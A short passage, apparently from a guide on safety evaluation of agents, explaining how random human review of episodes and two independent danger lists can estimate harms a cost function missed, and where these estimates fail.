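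- Ask people who didn't design the test to watch a random sample of episodes, including those with zero cost. If they watch 300 and see no unlisted harm, then at most about 1% of episodes contain harm that such a viewer would notice, at 95% confidence.
- Have two people list dangers independently and compare the lists. If one finds 12, the other finds 10 and 8 are on both lists, they have found 14 between them. The second person found 8 of the first person's 12, or two-thirds. If that holds for dangers in general, the second person's 10 are two-thirds of the total, which is then 15, so one is still missing.

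The last estimate will be too low if some dangers are hard for anyone to spot, because both people will tend to miss the same ones. None of these methods can put an upper limit on the amount of harm that leaves no trace in the recordings or that no viewer would recognise. Running more episodes doesn't help either, because a cost function that omits a danger will assign it zero cost however long the agent runs. A team with a clean record can say that it saw no failures of the kinds it listed, and it should publish the list.
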